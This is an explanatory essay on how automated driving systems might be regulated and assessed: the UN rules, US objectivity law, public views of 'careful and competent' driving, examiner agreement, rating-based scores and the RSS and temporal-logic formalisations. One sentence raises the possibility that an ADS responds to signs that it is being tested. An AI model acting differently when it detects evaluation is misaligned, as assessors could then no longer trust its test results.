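On 24 June 2026, UN members adopted two closely related texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and other members recognise the approval. Under a 1998 agreement, to which the US is a party, members agree on the technical content and then each start the process of putting some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it can't do so explains why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

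Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027. News reports gave a misleadingly early date, with UN News expecting the regulation to enter into force in about a month.

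The regulation requires, "as a general concept", that an ADS be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must support that claim with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks while it designs, tests and operates the ADS. Once vehicles are on sale, it must monitor them and report on their performance. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal commentary, contrasts this approach with fixed test procedures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the drafters chose it over a single performance metric.

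In a safety case for floods, a manufacturer might claim that its vehicle won't enter water too deep to cross safely. It would argue that the vehicle detects standing water, treats the depth as unknown unless it has measured it, and stops if it can't find another route. Its evidence might be 2,000 simulated floods, 60 runs through a flooded section of test track, and a log of every puddle its trial fleet encountered last winter. An assessor would then decide whether the evidence supports the argument, whether the argument supports the claim, and whether the pass criterion the manufacturer wrote for itself is good enough.

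An assessor can reach further than a fixed list of tests because she can ask about anything, such as what happens at night or how the vehicle distinguishes a flood from wet tarmac. She can also run confirmatory tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it, under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The same drafts suggest showing that a manufacturer's tests cover enough by considering the operating environment, the vehicle's competencies, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together. They acknowledge that none of these is enough alone. In a draft entry on tests of how the vehicle falls back to a safe state, the European Commission removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes. Its revised text encourages manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios.

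The proposed guidance calls the competent and careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator", according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Each manufacturer explains how it has worked out and applied the concept, taking national differences into account. It can compare the vehicle with a reference driver, such as the mathematical model in an earlier UN regulation on lane keeping, or show that the vehicle behaves as a good driver would. It can also combine methods, and assessors shouldn't presume that one is better than another. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum will consider the guidance in November 2026 and might adopt it in March 2027.

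Freedom to choose a method is sensible while nobody knows which one works best, but it makes verdicts hard to compare. Suppose one company shows that its vehicle avoids every collision that a model driver would avoid, and another shows that its vehicle would satisfy a panel of driving instructors. The first vehicle might fail the instructors' test because it hesitates at every roundabout, and the second might fail the model-driver test because it brakes too late. Both companies could still get approval for their vehicles as competent and careful.

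Even the provisions that look strict need interpretation. The draft global regulation stated that an ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions". Under a clarification that the engineering body SAE proposed for the guidance, a manufacturer whose vehicle collides with something during testing would have to analyse the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show how it had dealt with the problem before approval. A collision in testing therefore wouldn't automatically mean a fail. The regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic, and Britain proposed explaining that a vehicle may still join a motorway or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others have to adjust their speed. With that explanation, assessors will probably judge motorway junctions the same way, but they will still have to decide for themselves how long a vehicle may wait behind a parked van before the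 delay becomes unreasonable.

Regulators are still working out how to assess some of their requirements. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, listing requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Some of these mismatches may be drafting errors, but where a requirement really does lack an assessment provision, assessors have no agreed way to check it.

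### The American demand for objectivity

In the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, Congress required federal vehicle standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. Objective terms are important because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a model before it goes on sale. A manufacturer must therefore be able to determine whether its vehicles comply. If compliance depended on an official's opinion, a manufacturer could sell 100,000 cars in good faith and learn afterwards that they were illegal.

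A federal appeals court explained what "objective" means in Chrysler v. Department of Transportation (1972). The department had required cars to protect front-seat occupants in a crash without any action on their part, which led manufacturers towards airbags. Testers would crash a car with a dummy inside and measure the forces with instruments in the dummy's head and chest. Manufacturers complained that the department had specified parts of the dummy too loosely, including how easily its neck bent. Two laboratories could follow the specification, crash identical cars and get different readings, so the same model might pass at one and fail at the other.

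The court agreed and sent the standard back for the department to specify the dummy properly. It held that an objective test must be able to give identical results when a tester exactly duplicates the conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than on subjective opinions. It also accepted that a standard could require technology that manufacturers still had to develop.

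Even if examiners always agreed on which vehicles had passed cyclists considerately, a federal standard based on their verdicts would probably fail the court's test, because the verdicts would still be opinions. The regulator would have to find something an instrument could measure. For example, the Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and a laser can measure that gap. But a vehicle could meet that requirement and still be inconsiderate, for instance by following a nervous cyclist uphill for a mile at a distance of one car's length.

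The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most car manufacturers in the US, cited the objectivity requirement in objecting to parts of the draft global regulation. It said the draft gave no baseline for "competent and careful" or method for demonstrating equivalence, and did not state a pass-fail criterion for "behavioral competency". It also said the US couldn't simply copy traffic laws into a federal standard, because they vary from place to place and often call for judgement. It asked for measurable performance in specified scenarios instead.

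These criticisms are fair, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation isn't consistent about them. It asked regulators to replace the absolute ban on causing collisions with a standard of "unreasonable risk", which instruments can't measure any better than they can measure care. The manufacturers it represents also have an interest in keeping self-certification. Still, the group supported the global regulation overall, and the US voted for it in June. American officials could therefore back an open standard abroad that they would have trouble enforcing as a federal standard.

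According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency announced in March 2026 that it would write its own performance requirements for ADSs, and both the requirements and the test procedures will have to be objective. In July it announced A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE, to gather data and speed up the work. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the aim as the first standards for automated driving performance that can satisfy the Act's "strict objectivity requirements". The announcement didn't list the competencies the standards would cover. If they include "considerate" or "contextually appropriate" driving, the standards will need an objective proxy for it.

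NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which isn't subject to the same constraint, but manufacturers can ignore it without breaking a federal standard. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the guidance may cover safety cases, behavioural competencies, roadworks and obeying the laws of different states, and that NHTSA will take comments until at least July 2027.

NHTSA also uses its judgement when it grants exemptions. A company whose vehicles don't meet the existing standards, perhaps because they have no manual controls, can ask to deploy them anyway. NHTSA has given Zoox, a robotaxi company, an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The agency must find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest, and it can set whatever terms it considers "appropriate". NHTSA says it wants to be able to revise those terms because an ADS can change a great deal during a vehicle's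 life. So while the US works on an objective test of driving, its regulator is using discretion much as a British minister would.

### What each approach gives up

The best argument for an open standard is that it can cover hazards that nobody listed. If the law consisted only of specified tests, and none included a fallen power cable, an automated vehicle that drove over one would still have complied. Under the British draft, a regulator could say that driving over the cable was not a contextually appropriate response to a hazard. The Department for Transport expects the draft's principles to be useful for decisions about sanctions. An open standard is also harder to game. A manufacturer that knows the test uses a child-sized dummy stepping out from behind a white van can tune its vehicle to handle dummies and white vans in particular.

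But an open standard deals with the cable mostly after the event. Although its wording covers cables from the start, the assessor who approved the vehicle may have overlooked them, just as the author of a test list did. She can ask questions that go beyond a fixed test, which may uncover the weakness, but the word "appropriate" doesn't help her predict what the vehicle will do. The standard makes it possible to blame the manufacturer, and fear of blame may lead it to look for such cases itself. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the vehicle will stop.

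An advantage of objective tests is that everyone knows what result is needed to pass. A small company gets the same treatment as a large one with good contacts in the ministry, and anyone with the equipment can verify a pass. Under an open-ended standard, a manufacturer has to guess what will be accepted. Suppose its safety case contains ten debatable arguments and an assessor has an 80% chance of accepting each. If the decisions are independent, the chance that she accepts all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In practice she would probably ask for more evidence before rejecting the application, but the company still couldn't know in advance how much would be enough.

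However, an objective test shows only what the vehicle does under the test conditions. The laboratories in the Chrysler case needed identical dummies to get identical readings, and a road test needs the same degree of control. To make the result repeatable, a tester has to stop varying conditions such as the light, the parked cars and the path of the dummy. She can restore some of the variety by drawing conditions at random from a published range and setting a pass mark for the whole set.

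Regulators can use both approaches, as traffic law does with speed limits and bans on careless driving. China is writing a national regulation that starts from the UN text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests that the testable parts of the global regulation could become American standards, and that other kinds of rules could cover procedural and reporting duties.

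Combining a careful-driver standard with objective tests looks like the most promising way to regulate common sense and intuition. Intuition suits objective tests better, because recordings can supply the right answers. Common sense depends on human judges, so a regulator would probably need an open standard for it, such as the careful driver. Manufacturers can predict the verdict only if those judges tend to agree.

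## How people judge driving, and how far they agree

A test of common sense in driving depends on people's judgments, which may differ. Two people who watch a car turn back from a flood may disagree about whether that was sensible or timid, even though two measurements of the flood's depth should be nearly the same. Researchers have asked members of the public what good driving is, checked whether driving examiners give consistent results, and collected ratings of driving in particular scenes.

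### What people said in the workshops

The Department for Transport workshops in which people mentioned common sense and intuition took place in Leicester, Stirling and Acle, a rural community in Norfolk. Each place had one session for drivers and another for non-drivers, with 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers in all. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), by Balazs Csuvar, Edward Houghton, Lara Suraci and Nick Reed, says this kind of "deliberative" research gives people time to learn about a complex issue and weigh other viewpoints before they form an opinion. Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and discussed which evidence would convince them.

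The suggestion to add "common sense" to "careful" and "competent" came from both drivers and non-drivers in Leicester. The non-drivers there also wanted automated vehicles to show common sense in their decisions and to judge people's body language. The study doesn't attribute "awareness" or "intuition" to a particular group. Participants considered awareness crucial but very human, and thought it might be difficult for a vehicle to demonstrate. They reached a similar conclusion about intuition.

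People in the other two places asked for similar abilities in different words. Drivers in Stirling said the benchmark lacked "experience". One of them wrote that a 17-year-old who has just passed the test may be careful and competent, but someone with thirty years of driving has dealt with a far greater variety of situations. Drivers in Acle talked about anticipating farm machinery and wildlife, and understanding what cyclists can and can't do. These answers are more useful for writing requirements than the label "common sense", because a tester could stage the situations they describe.

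Some of the groups' expectations conflicted. Drivers in Acle said that an automated vehicle should cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre requires it. Non-drivers in Acle wanted it to follow the Highway Code exactly, or to break the law only to avoid an accident. If a fallen branch blocked one lane beside a solid white line, a vehicle that carefully crossed the line to pass it would probably satisfy the drivers but might not satisfy the non-drivers.

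Participants also disagreed about how demanding the standard is. One non-driver in Stirling thought that half of drivers are careful and competent, while others in the group equated the standard with the top 5%. If the two sides judged the same hundred drivers, they would disagree about at least 45 of them. Most people in the driver groups thought that most drivers meet the standard, but none of the Leicester non-drivers thought so.

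The organisers gave all participants the same figures for deaths and serious injuries on the roads, but this did little to bring their views closer together. Those who already thought well of drivers often said the numbers were proportionate to the amount of driving, and those who didn't said they were high. A few non-drivers in Acle changed their minds after seeing the figures.

Participants agreed more when the organisers described a road incident. They rarely accepted any excuse for it and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Knowing how the incident ended may have made it look more avoidable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. To get useful judgements on the flooded road, a tester would have to stop the recording at the water's edge and ask what the driver should do next, before anyone learned how deep the water was.

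### What the surveys measured

Participants filled in online surveys before and after the workshops. The share who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% to 72.6%. The share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%, and the share who said no fell from 17.2% to 10.7%, so most of the change came from people who had been undecided. The share who agreed that the same standard can apply to humans and automated vehicles rose from 54.6% to 89.3%.

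The organisers' explanations may have caused much of this shift. They showed participants a graph of driving quality on which careful and competent drivers were well above average, and support increased once people understood the phrase that way. According to the study, this comparison may have won more support than the words alone would have. The study had no control group that discussed the benchmark without the graph. About 87 people answered the first survey and 84 the second, and they were not a representative sample of the public. The department published the study without the annexes containing the workshop materials and survey questions, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how leading these were.

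Even a representative survey of this kind would have measured only whether people accept the benchmark. Researchers would have to show people the same drives and have each person mark them independently to find out whether they apply the benchmark the same way.

The second survey also asked which type of information people would trust most to show that an automated vehicle is safe:

| Type of information | Participants who chose it |
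|---|---|
| Independent certification or audits | 35 |
| Real-world outcomes, such as collisions and injuries | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent human driver | 11 |
| Performance in challenging or rare scenarios | 8 |
| Clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Many participants would apparently prefer to leave the judgement to an independent specialist. A Leicester driver who had been an instructor for 22 years said automated vehicles should match an experienced driving instructor. Others liked the idea of using the advanced driving test, in which a supervisor scores a driver who is trying hard to pass.

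### Driving examiners as the measuring instrument

Two British agencies have together adapted the driving examiner's assessment framework into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. They are the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves types of vehicle. The Department for Transport says officials will first use the competencies to consider applications for commercial pilot schemes, and it expects them to help with full authorisation later.

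In the human driving test, an examiner watches the candidate drive and compares what she sees with a list of competencies, as DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking* explains. The Chief Driving Examiner sets the standard, experienced trainers teach it, and supervisors check examiners' work to keep the marking uniform. One serious or dangerous fault is enough to fail, but the examiner has to judge whether a fault involved actual or potential danger. If a learner overtakes a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare, examiners may disagree about whether that is a serious fault.

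The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is working on how to assess automated lane keeping systems, which drive on certain roads while the person at the wheel serves as a backup. The benchmark it is considering is a careful and competent driver, defined as someone who drives well enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. RDW's assessment compares the system's driving with categories taken from various standards for human drivers. RDW also worked with the research organisation TNO on what "competent and careful" means and how to measure it, according to TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024).

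RDW's definition is more concrete than "careful and competent", because a regulator could find twenty people who meet it and record their speeds and gaps on the same motorway. However, those people meet it because somebody judged their driving good enough, so the definition relies on the same kind of judgement as a driving test.

Britain has a similar entry test for its driving examiners. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes a drive of about 45 minutes on different types of road. For about five minutes, the applicant must say aloud what she observes, how she is prioritising risks and what she plans to do. This gives the assessor evidence of anticipation that may not be visible in the driving. An applicant who has noticed a child between two parked cars might mention the child well before she needs to brake.

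### How consistent examiners are

In late 1998, the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) studied how reliable the British driving test was by asking people who had booked a test to take a second one within a few days, with a different examiner. Candidates didn't learn the first result until they had finished both tests, and they got a certificate if they passed either. Baughan and Simpson's *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* presents initial findings from 20 test centres. Baughan and Sexton's *Driving Tests* reports that the two results differed for a substantial proportion of candidates.

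The examiners may still have been reliable. Baughan and Sexton argue that much of the difference probably came from candidates, who drove better on one day than on the other. If a candidate drives well enough to pass with probability *p* on any given day, two perfect examiners testing on different days will record different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% for a borderline candidate with *p* = 0.5, and still 18% for a good one with *p* = 0.9.

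Bjørnskau (2003) studied examiners more directly in Norway. Candidates and examiners from several local road administrations used a single route in and around the city of Moss, and two examiners evaluated each candidate. Their evaluations differed significantly, and the examiner's gender and experience seemed to be the most important factors. It would be hard to explain that pattern by candidates driving worse than usual that day. Swedish researchers, however, judged the agreement between examiners in their country satisfactory.

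The rule that one serious fault fails a candidate can magnify small disagreements. If a drive has three borderline moments, and any examiner has an independent 20% chance of recording a serious fault at each, two examiners will agree about any one moment 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But each has only a 51% chance of passing the candidate (0.8³), so they will agree on the final result about half the time.

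Automated vehicles could make agreement between examiners easier to study, because an examiner doesn't have to sit in the car. DVSA could record one drive from several cameras and show it to fifty examiners. They would all be judging the same driving, so any difference between their verdicts would come from the examiners. DVSA could also find out which moments they disagreed on and rewrite the guidance on those.

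It would need to report the results carefully, because two assessors will often agree by chance when most driving is good. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which two assessors agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose each of two assessors accepts 95 out of 100 clips, and they agree on 92. That sounds impressive, but chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.16. Each assessor rejected five clips, and they had only one of those in common. A manufacturer could quote the 92% in a safety case even though the assessors almost never agreed about which driving was bad.

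Consistent examiners could still be measuring the wrong thing. Men in Britain pass the practical test more often than women, but TRL's *Equality in the driving test* notes that men have a higher risk of injury collisions when they start driving. One possible reason is that learners behave differently once the examiner has gone. That should be less of a problem with an ADS, if the company deploys the same software that was tested and the system doesn't respond to signs that it is being tested.

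Researchers tested thirty experienced drivers on the road and in two simulators, and found only weak relationships between how well they drove in different scenarios. If performance in one situation is a poor predictor of performance in another even for experienced humans, examiners should be cautious about assuming that an ADS that handles roundabouts well will also cope with floods.

### Asking people which drive is better

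People can compare two drives without being able to define good driving. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Bassam Helou and colleagues (2021) took 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked multiple annotators which of two ways they preferred. They then predicted these choices with high accuracy from how much each drive broke 14 rules written by experts. The annotators' preferences must therefore have had a fair amount in common, because no model could accurately predict random choices.

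Comparisons are easier for people than marking, but they don't supply a pass mark. A rater who prefers one drive to another may think both were dangerous. Majority preferences can also go round in a circle. Suppose a van has stopped in the lane, and a vehicle can wait behind it, creep past or pull out briskly:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | creep | pull out |
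| B | creep | pull out | wait |
| C | pull out | wait | creep |

These three raters prefer waiting to creeping, creeping to pulling out, and pulling out to waiting, each by two votes to one. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the group has no favourite because every option loses to another.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses ratings to score planned paths. Its public dataset, *WOD-E2E* (2025), covers difficult driving situations, each of a kind that makes up less than 0.03% of daily driving. It contains 4,021 segments of roughly 11 seconds each, about 12 hours in total. A driving system receives the camera images and plans a path. Researchers usually score the plan by its distance from the path the recorded vehicle took, but there is often more than one good way to drive. If the recorded vehicle passed to the left of a fallen branch, a system that planned to pass on the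 right would score badly even if both ways were safe.

Waymo's "rater feedback score" instead measures how closely the planned path matches paths that human raters have assessed. If raters approved of going round the branch on either side, a system could score well with either path. At the flood, raters might give a high score for stopping at the edge and a low one for driving in, so nobody would have to write a rule about water. The raters would still need to imagine what could go wrong, however, because the score is "open-loop", meaning that nobody carries out the plan and other road users don't respond to it. That is a serious limitation when a vehicle edges out to see whether a bus will let it in, since the right next move depends on what the bus driver does.

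Developers now use the score to compare systems. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning* (2026) is about vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and language into actions such as a driving path. It lists the ten best published methods on Waymo's hidden test, including SimWAM with 7.84 and FROST-Drive with 7.856. The difference of 0.016 may mean very little. Waymo's validation data has 478 scenes with scores. If a new group of raters randomly moved each scene's score up or down by about a point, the average over that many scenes would move by about 0.05. Some of that movement would affect both systems equally, but the rest, from scenes where they planned different paths, could easily reverse their order.

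The rater feedback score is the mean of scores in eleven categories of situation, so it can also hide a weakness in one of them. A system that scores 8 in ten categories and 4 in the other gets 7.6, only slightly less than one that scores 8 in all eleven. A regulator who used such ratings would probably want a minimum score in each category as well as an overall pass mark.

Developers can also train their systems on human ratings. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning* uses 120 of the 478 scored scenes for training and the other 358 to compare methods. Training on ratings may be a good way to teach a system judgement that nobody can put into words, but the scenes used for training can no longer test the system independently. Waymo keeps the ratings for its final test hidden, and a regulator would also have to hide its ratings and replace the scenes regularly.

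### Turning verdicts into a pass mark

A regulator can make human verdicts more repeatable by having more people judge each manoeuvre. Suppose 70% of competent assessors would accept a particular manoeuvre. Two assessors picked at random will agree 58% of the time. Two panels of nine, whose members vote independently and decide by majority, will agree 82% of the time, and two panels of 25 will agree 97%. But if opinion is evenly split, two panels will agree only half the time, however large they are.

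A regulator could avoid this problem by failing a manoeuvre only if at least 20 of 25 assessors reject it. If half of all assessors would reject the manoeuvre, a panel will fail it only about 2 times in 1,000. If 95% would reject it, a panel will fail it about 999 times in 1,000. Verdicts would still vary when about 80% of assessors object, but they would be consistent in clear cases. Such a test would meet the conditions of a stated criterion and a repeatable verdict, although it would probably still count as opinion under the American objectivity rule.

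The regulator would have to decide who sits on the panel. Leicester's non-drivers had a much lower opinion of ordinary driving than most drivers did, and they are the people who encounter automated vehicles on foot. If all 25 assessors were driving examiners, their verdicts might be more consistent but leave out what worries pedestrians. A mixed panel would represent more of the public, but its members would probably disagree more often.

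On this evidence, people can probably recognise bad judgement reliably enough to fail a vehicle that drives into a flood of unknown depth or speeds past a child chasing a ball. Nobody has yet shown this with a large panel assessing automated driving, but the test would be cheap to run. People are less likely to agree about when a vehicle should cross a solid line, how long it should wait behind a van, or whether it should hold up traffic to give a nervous cyclist more room. With a high threshold for failure, almost any behaviour would pass in these cases, even though drivers in Leicester expected competence to show in such "grey" areas. Adding assessors wouldn't help, because the drivers and non-drivers in Acle understood the road markings equally well but disagreed about whether keeping to them should come first.

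## Writing driving judgement as formulas and ranked rules

A panel of assessors has to look at every new manoeuvre. Engineers have tried to avoid this by writing the judgement down once, as formulas or ranked rules, so that a computer can check any drive and always reach the same verdict on it. Choosing the formulas still involves many of the judgements a panel would make.

### From the duty of care to a following distance

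In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned the legal duty of care into inequalities. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. They offer their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as one interpretation of the duty, precise enough for mathematical proof. They preferred proof to statistics because showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the driving whenever they changed the planning software.

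RSS formalises five rules that they describe as "common sense":

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

A vehicle can't always avoid an accident, because other cars on a motorway can surround it and drive into it. The goal of RSS is therefore a vehicle that never causes an accident.

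The first rule, that the car behind is always responsible for a collision, needed work before Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote any algebra. If two cars are climbing a hill and the front one rolls back into the other, then by common sense the front car is to blame. They set such cases aside and refined their definitions later. They had no formula for common sense, so they checked the rule against their own view of who was to blame.

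The safe following distance is calculated for the worst case. A rear car is travelling at speed *v* behind a front car at speed *u* when the front car suddenly brakes at *B*, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car accelerates at rate *a* throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at *b*, the gentlest braking the model permits in an emergency.

1. During the response time, the rear car covers *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ.
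2. It then needs a further (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) to stop.
3. The front car stops in *u*² / (2*B*).

If the two cars are ever at the same speed, the front one is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the very end, and the rear car just avoids a collision if it starts at a distance of

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

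or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose that both cars are doing 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The result depends heavily on how hard the rear car will brake:

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's distance while responding | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
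| Rear car's distance while braking | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's distance while braking | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe gap | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap falls below *d*. It may carry on for ρ seconds, accelerating at no more than *a*, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response restores a safe gap or stops the car before the two touch. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this reasoning to lane changes, junctions and hidden road users, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone obeyed RSS.

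### Who decides what is reasonable

The proof holds for both 43 metres and 24 metres, so it gives no reason to prefer either value of *b*. A vehicle that follows at 30 metres breaks the rule under one value and obeys it under the other. At this speed, the Highway Code's two-second gap is 40 metres, so a careful driver might find 24 metres alarming. A manufacturer could reply that its vehicle reacts faster than a person and will brake at 6 m/s², and that in heavy traffic other cars would cut into a 43-metre gap.

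Choosing *B* involves a similar trade-off. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, which leaves a rear car that relied on the 43-metre gap 5 metres short in the worst case. A cautious regulator could assume harder braking, but that lengthens the required gap. If *B* is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as already standing still, and the gap grows to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that an infinite *B* wouldn't allow a normal flow of traffic, and that regulation should set the parameters to "reasonable" values.

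So a regulator who adopts RSS still has to judge what is reasonable, but only for a short list of numbers. This is progress because evidence can inform the choice of those numbers. For example, recordings of ordinary traffic could show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², though the regulator would still have to decide what frequency is acceptable.

For a set of common driving situations, the 2022 standard IEEE 2846 identifies what a safety model should assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but it doesn't set the values. Two manufacturers could both follow the standard while one assumed braking of up to 8 m/s² and the other up to 6 m/s². The lower figure would reduce the 43-metre gap to 35 metres.

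*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, gives a reason to doubt that RSS has one right set of numbers. RSS is meant to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving, and the paper calls that distinction "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

### The pedestrian's glance

RSS treats pedestrians in much the same way as cars. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, so a vehicle must be able to stop before it reaches anywhere a pedestrian could get to in an emergency. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stationary pedestrian with a response time of 0.5 seconds who can speed up or slow down at 2 m/s². She could move 25 centimetres while responding and another 25 while stopping, so the vehicle has to stay outside a circle around her with a radius of 50 centimetres.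 On a faster road with a pavement, the vehicle has priority and may assume that nobody on the pavement will suddenly run into the road.

On that kind of road, RSS leaves out the driver's intuition about the pedestrian who looks round. His glance doesn't change his position or speed, and nothing else in the model's inequalities could reflect it. A vehicle could ignore the glance and still comply fully, and if he then stepped out too late for it to stop, it wouldn't be responsible under RSS.

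RSS lets a vehicle assume that hidden pedestrians won't emerge faster than some limit. A human driver who sees a ball roll out from between parked cars stops relying on any such assumption, because a running child has become much more likely. Engineers could add a rule that raises the limit when a ball appears, but they would have to anticipate this cue and each of the others, such as dogs, scooters and ice cream vans.

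### A stop sign in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern the order of events. Researchers often write these in temporal logic, a notation with symbols such as □ for "always" and U for "until". Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, show Rule 171 of the Highway Code in this form. It tells drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign, and to wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off:

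exists(ST, JC) → □ ( stop(AV, JC) U ( exists(SG, JC) ∧ ( exists(SG, JC) U enter(AV, JC) ) ) )

In words, if the junction (JC) has a stop sign (ST), the autonomous vehicle (AV) always stays stopped there until there is a safe gap (SG), and the gap lasts until the vehicle enters. A computer can check this formula against a recorded drive, but only after somebody has defined each term:

| Term | What somebody still has to decide |
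|---|---|
| exists(ST, JC) | whether a faded or half-hidden sign counts |
| stop(AV, JC) | how close to the line, and for how long |
| exists(SG, JC) | how large a gap is safe |
| enter(AV, JC) | which part of the vehicle has to cross the line |

"Safe gap" is the vaguest of these. Suppose the vehicle needs five seconds to clear the junction and traffic is approaching at 13 metres per second. An approaching car covers 65 metres in that time, so the gap must be longer than that. A one-second margin makes it 78 metres, and a three-second margin makes it 104. An engineer who defines the margin as "enough not to make the other driver brake" then has to define braking, which is the kind of regress Wittgenstein described.

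The formula also contains a mistake unrelated to vagueness. Under the usual definition of "until", "*p* until *q*" is true if *q* is true immediately, even if *p* is never true. If the road is clear when the vehicle arrives and stays clear, the vehicle can therefore satisfy the formula without stopping, although the Highway Code requires it to stop even on an empty road. Adding a second clause, that the vehicle shall not enter until it has stopped, would fix this. The mistake is easy to miss because the English paraphrase sounds right.

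*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) distinguishes *codification*, which puts the structure of a rule into logic, from *concretization*, which gives its terms a definite meaning. Researchers have done a lot of codification. According to *TR2MTL* (2024), they had by then translated selected German and international rules on intersections, motorways, safe distances and overtaking by hand. *TR2MTL* uses a language model to automate such translations into metric temporal logic, which can also express durations, such as "within three seconds". This could save a lot of labour, but somebody would still have to check the output for mistakes like the one at the stop sign, and a language model can't extract the missing numbers from the text of the law because they aren't there.

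Temporal logic can also measure how robustly a vehicle complies with a rule, as well as whether it complies. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists this as an advantage. If the rule is to keep at least 40 metres behind the car in front, a drive whose smallest gap was 37 metres scores −3, and one whose smallest gap was 55 metres scores +15. An assessor can use such scores to tell a narrow failure from a comfortable pass, which a panel might struggle to do consistently.

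Schwammberger and Alves extended a spatial logic whose formulas describe which stretches of road are free and which a car occupies or plans to occupy. Their model of the road has lanes and junctions but no pavements, so they can't express that a pedestrian is about to cross. Instead, they represent the pedestrian as a static object that is either present or absent, which they compare to a virtual crossing that appears whenever someone wants to cross. The logic takes it as given that the pedestrian wants to cross, but working that out is the part that takes intuition.

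### Why traffic law doesn't define good driving

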